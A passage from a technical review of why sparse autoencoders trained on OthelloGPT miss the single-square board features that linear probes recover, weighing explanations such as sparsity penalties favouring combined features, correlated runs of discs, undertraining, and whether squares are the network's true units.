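Exactly one of these is active in each case, and the reconstruction is always perfect. If the three cases are equally common, the average penalty is 1.14, compared with 1.33 for separate features. The average number of active features also falls from 1.33 to 1, so a penalty on L0 would favour the same solution.

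This dictionary has no feature for A. "A only" and "both" each catch half of the cases where A is true, and together they catch all of them. That would explain why Karvonen and colleagues found much lower scores for coverage than for board reconstruction. Bloom, who had also trained autoencoders on OthelloGPT, made the same argument in a comment on Huben's results. He predicted that combinations of features would classify the board well even where single features did not. The high reconstruction scores later confirmed his prediction, but they don't show where the combinations come from, because they would also be high if the network itself stored combinations.

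Till's solution requires separate encoder and decoder weights. Huben's first dictionary used the same direction for both, so a feature with the direction (1, 0) would respond as strongly to (1, 1) as to (1, 0) and could not represent "A only". His count of 9 must therefore have another cause.

For disc ownership, the argument does work with tied weights. Suppose a square adds +1 along its own axis if it holds an own disc, −1 if it holds an enemy disc and 0 if it is empty. Two occupied squares then give four possible activations, (±1, ±1). Four single-square features would reconstruct each activation with a penalty of 2, while the same number of features along the diagonals would reduce the penalty to 1.41. When only one square is occupied, the diagonals have the higher penalty, 1.41 instead of 1. If squares fill at independent random times over the game, both are occupied a third of the time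 and exactly one is occupied another third. The average penalty is then 6% lower for the diagonals, which gives training only a weak incentive to use them.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested almost the same arrangement in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Each input contained one of two *x* features and one of two *y* features, and a small network stored each pair in opposite directions. Autoencoders trained on this network mostly learned the diagonals, whatever the learning rate or penalty. A commenter pointed out, and Anders largely agreed, that the diagonals were the main directions of variation in this data, so the data gave no reason to treat the original axes as the true features.

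In another version, 75% of inputs contained only one feature. The autoencoders found the original features more often, but still not reliably. Single features should have the lower penalty with these inputs, so the remaining failures probably occurred because training got stuck in a poor solution. Till noticed a similar problem in the main experiment, where many of the autoencoders had not found the solution that minimized their loss.

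Other synthetic experiments show that autoencoders do not always learn combinations. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered independent features perfectly when it had exactly as many hidden units as there were features. It failed when one feature appeared only together with a more general one. A dictionary of 8,192 features for OthelloGPT is 64 times larger than the number of own-disc and enemy-disc facts, so it can represent many combinations too.

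However, an autoencoder with spare room doesn't necessarily use it this way. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that sufficiently wide autoencoders could treat independent synthetic features additively, meaning that the set of units active for two features together was close to the union of the sets for each alone. This did not hold in language models. When they added compatible adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", some of the units active for the noun turned off. The language model's own representation of the noun may also have changed, so the autoencoder isn't necessarily the cause.

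A similar test on OthelloGPT would be easier to interpret. Researchers could push an activation along a probe direction to change the represented owner of one disc, then count the features that change. If features represent single squares, one should turn off and another turn on, but if they represent combinations of squares, several should change.

Till also warned that a dictionary might use its features for common combinations and leave out rare facts. In the invented example, suppose the dictionary has only three features and there is a rare third fact, C, also with a unit direction. With a squared error and a λ of 0.1, replacing C's feature with one for "A and B" lowers the loss only if A and B occur together more than about 16 times as often as C. This could matter in chess, where some pieces hardly ever reach some squares. Rarity is less likely to explain missing squares in Othello,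 because players fill most of the board in a typical game.

### Runs of neighbouring discs

Combination features reduce the sparsity penalty more when the facts they combine often occur together, and the rules of Othello guarantee this for neighbouring discs. Every move must flank opposing discs, so it leaves an unbroken line of at least three discs with one owner. One commenter on Huben's results suggested that if such runs are common, encoding them whole may give a lower loss than encoding each square. With perpendicular unit directions, the penalty for a run of five discs is 5 if each disc has its own feature and √5, or about 2.24, if one feature encodes the whole run. Huben's feature for white discs from F2 to F6 is the kind this would produce.

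The total saving depends on how often each run appears. If five squares each held a white disc in a quarter of positions, independently, all five would hold one in about one position in 1,000. Flipping must make runs more common than this, but the dictionary studies don't report how common they are. If correlated squares are the main cause of the difference between dictionary features and probe directions, changing the training method may have little effect, but training on different positions could change the dictionary a lot.

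The number of active features (L0) also affects whether a dictionary mixes features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that BatchTopK autoencoders mix correlated features when L0 is too low, because this improves the reconstruction. When L0 is too high, they find other poor solutions that also mix features. Huben's dictionary had far more features active at once than it would need for one per square, so a shortage did not force it to merge squares, but it may have had too many. An L1 penalty also depends on the total activation rather than the number of active features, so it can favor merging at any L0.

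### Patterns that make a move legal

After layer 6, OthelloGPT has one layer left before it predicts a move. A pattern such as "c4 is empty, d4 is yours and e4 is mine" is more useful for that prediction than the three facts separately, because it makes c4 a legal move. The bag-of-heuristics account describes many neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect such patterns. If their outputs dominate the late residual stream, a dictionary trained there should contain patterns rather than individual squares, even if the autoencoder works correctly.

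Two earlier findings fit this explanation. Huben's dictionaries matched more squares at layer 3 than at layer 6, and edits along probe directions have worked mostly in the middle layers. Probes can still be accurate in late layers because what an earlier layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe can read information that the network no longer uses.

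However, the neurons that detect these patterns seem to take single squares as input. For each neuron, Singh and colleagues listed the facts whose probe directions aligned unusually strongly with its input weights, and these overlapped with the facts in the neuron's decision tree. Trees that used projections onto the probe directions also predicted the neurons about as well as trees that used the true board. A dictionary for layer 5 would therefore need features for squares as well as patterns.

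In Karvonen's comparison across layers, the amount of board information in his dictionaries rose and fell with the amount that probes could read. This is also hard to reconcile with a simple switch from squares to patterns, which should have made single-square features scarcer in late layers while probes stayed accurate. Such a switch probably accounts for some of the pattern features in late layers, but not for the whole gap between features and probes.

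### Squares that do not affect the next move

Many discs don't affect which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested whether an Othello network represents the squares holding these discs less well. They trained a transformer on random games and fitted linear probes to its residual stream. The probes were less accurate for these irrelevant squares than for relevant ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The probes still did better than chance on the irrelevant squares.

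Rofin and colleagues also asked why a network trained to predict the next move represents irrelevant squares. They divided the training signal for the representation at a given move into three parts. The *direct* part comes from predicting the next move. The *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions, which can use the representation through attention. The *shared* part arises because the network uses the same weights at every move, so a computation it learns for one move also runs at others. They repeated the training run with the same random seed and data, and estimated how much each part moved the representation towards its final form. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals.

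| Part of the training signal | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part has no clear effect on irrelevant squares. The network seems to learn these squares mainly because it needs the same computation at other moves, and to a lesser extent because of pre-caching.

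This could affect a dictionary more than a probe. A probe can amplify a weak signal without penalty, but representing a weak signal lowers an autoencoder's loss only slightly. With a squared error, adding a feature whose correct activation is *a* lowers the loss by (*a* − λ/2)² if *a* is above λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the reduction is 0.90 for an activation of 1 but only 0.06 for an activation of 0.3. If irrelevant squares have weaker activations, a feature for "c4 is mine" might be active only when c4 matters for the next move. It would then have high precision and low recall, which is common among dictionary features.

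Rofin and colleagues did not train autoencoders on their Othello network, so this link is speculative. Lower probe accuracy could come from a noisier signal rather than a weaker one. In Li and colleagues' network, where probes misclassify only 0.4% of squares, the difference in probe accuracy must be small in absolute terms. Researchers could test the link by computing coverage separately for positions where a square is relevant and positions where it isn't.

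### Undertrained dictionaries

Undertraining is the simplest explanation. It probably accounts for part of Huben's low count, since his results were still improving with more training. He also found that the sparsity penalty worked only within a narrow range. Outside that range, the dictionary either had no active features or explained none of the variance.

This explanation and Till's make opposite predictions. If training has not gone far enough, more data should bring single features closer to the probes. If the loss rewards combinations, better optimization could produce more of them. The later results favour Till's view. Dictionaries trained on about 14 times as much data as Huben's rebuilt most of the Othello board, but their single features still fell well short of the probes.

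### Whether squares are the right answer key

Huben's case rests on evidence that the network represents the state of the board's squares and uses it to predict moves. Probes can read the squares, and edits along the probe directions change the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. The squares are therefore a part of what the network represents that people can understand, and Huben's dictionary missed most of them. They were also a fair target because he chose them before training the autoencoder. If the method misses known features in a small network, researchers have little reason to trust it to find important ones in a network where they don't know what to look for.

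Bloom replied that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning the set of concepts a network uses. OthelloGPT must represent something that lets it predict legal moves, but many sets of concepts would make that possible. A probe's success shows that information is available, but the network may not compute with the probe's direction as a unit. Bloom thought that nobody understood OthelloGPT's algorithm well enough to say what an autoencoder should find. Apart from legal moves, he saw no clear reason to expect features that classify the board.

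Huben, who posts as Robert Aizi, agreed with the principle but thought it made the result more interesting. He imagined a network with two sets of concepts, one that people can understand and one that is "alien". An autoencoder might find many interpretable features in such a network and still miss the human-understandable set. He worried that the same could happen with an advanced AI system. He presented Othello as one example of what can go wrong, and reworded the main claims of his report after Bloom objected that they were too strong.

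Bloom's two arguments differ on whether the dictionaries are accurate. If single squares are not the network's units, a dictionary without single-square features may be accurate. If single squares are its units, and the L1 penalty splits a feature for A into one for "A and B" and another for "A without B", the dictionary misrepresents the network. High precision and low recall are consistent with both arguments.

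Du and colleagues also doubt the probes, arguing that they mainly detect features useful for classification. For the squares of an Othello board, this understates the evidence for the probes, because edits along the probe directions work well.

### Removing the probe directions

Singh and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT has a second representation of the board that the usual probes miss. They trained a probe for each square on the residual stream after layer 5, using 50,000 games, and the probes reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 other games. A probe's prediction depends only on the differences between its three directions, which span a plane. They set the activations' components in that plane to zero and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes' accuracy was 33%, which they describe as no better than random guessing. They conclude that the representation is unique.

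The figure is surprisingly low. About half the squares in an average position are empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" should get about 50%. Singh and colleagues may have balanced the three answers, in which case chance would be 33%. Even then, the rest of the residual stream should contain some information about whether a square is empty. For example, a square is more likely to be empty early in the game, and it must be empty if it is a legal move. If a new probe can use none of this information, it may have failed to train properly, so the result needs replication.

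If this result holds up, it counts against the simplest version of Huben's worry, in which the network keeps two linear copies of the board and the dictionary finds the wrong one. Any feature with linear information about a square would have to draw it from the same plane that the probe reads, so a feature for a run of discs would overlap with the probe directions for the squares in that run. The test covers only one layer and would not detect a nonlinear copy.

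The result does not show whether the network's units are squares or combinations of squares. In the example with activations of (±1, ±1), removing the first coordinate leaves no information about the first square for a new probe to find, if the two squares' owners are independent. This holds whether the network uses the axes or the diagonals as its units, because the activations are the same in both cases.

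Edits along probe directions have the same limitation. Adding (2, 0) to (−1, 1) gives (1, 1), which can be described either as changing the owner of one disc or as replacing one combination with another. Evidence about which units the network itself uses has to come from how its layers read and write the activations. This evidence is mixed so far. Late neurons appear to read single squares, but one neuron in layer 1 pushes three neighbouring squares towards "yours" at once.

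### Squares and owners as parts of a shared structure

A list of 192 probe directions leaves out how they relate to one another. "c4 is mine" and "c4 is yours" have a square in common, while "c4 is mine" and "d4 is mine" have an owner in common. Lee and colleagues built these relations into a *tensor product* probe, which computes the score for square *s* and content *c* as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top}\, M(x)\, f_c.$$

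Here $r_s$ is a vector for the square, $f_c$ is a vector for its content (mine, yours or empty), and $M(x)$ is a matrix that the probe computes from the activation *x*. In the main version, $r_s$ has 52 numbers and $f_c$ has two. One main axis of the content vectors separates empty squares from occupied ones, and another separates own discs from enemy discs.

If the tensor product probe used 64 numbers for each square, it would just be another way of writing the ordinary probes. It uses 52, so it has to compress the ordinary probes, but it still reaches 99% accuracy. To check whether any compression would work as well, Lee and colleagues used singular value decomposition to reduce the 192 directions to fewer dimensions. This version had about as many parameters as the tensor product probe but read only 85% of squares correctly. The division into squares and contents therefore captures real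 regularities in the directions.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belong to adjacent squares. The row and column distances between squares explain 54% of the variation in the vectors' similarity. As a control, Lee and colleagues encoded real Othello positions with random vectors instead of OthelloGPT's activations, and these distances then explained 24%. So the games and the form of the probe produce only part of the geometry.

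An ordinary dictionary cannot use this structure because it only adds features together. Suppose it had separate features for "c4", "d4", "mine" and "yours". If c4 held the player's disc and d4 the opponent's, all four would be active, as they would be if the discs were swapped. To distinguish the two positions, the dictionary needs features that each combine a square with its contents. Lee and colleagues ask whether some autoencoder features represent such interactions between parts.

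The shared structure alone doesn't explain why single-square features are missing. The tensor product description represents a board as a sum of 64 terms, one for each square, and a flat dictionary with 192 features could represent the same sum. Overlap between the representations of neighbouring squares may matter more. A feature halfway between two unit directions leaves half of either one's squared length unexplained if they are perpendicular, but only a quarter if their cosine similarity is 0.5. With such overlap, a feature for a small region could approximate several squares at once. The size of this effect is unknown because Lee and colleagues measured similarity between the probe's square vectors rather than between directions in the residual stream.

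They do not claim that OthelloGPT itself stores squares and owners as separate parts. Edits with the tensor product probe and edits with ordinary probes both produce almost no errors in the predicted moves, so this test is not evidence for one description over the other.

Lee and colleagues' random-vector control could help separate the effects of the autoencoder's loss from those of the network. It gives each combination of square and content its own random vector and represents each real position as the sum of 64 of them, so the true features are single squares by construction. They used this data only for probes. If an autoencoder trained on it also learned features for runs of discs, the loss and the game statistics would be enough to produce them. If it recovered the single squares instead, the combinations in OthelloGPT's dictionaries would more likely reflect how the network represents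 the board.
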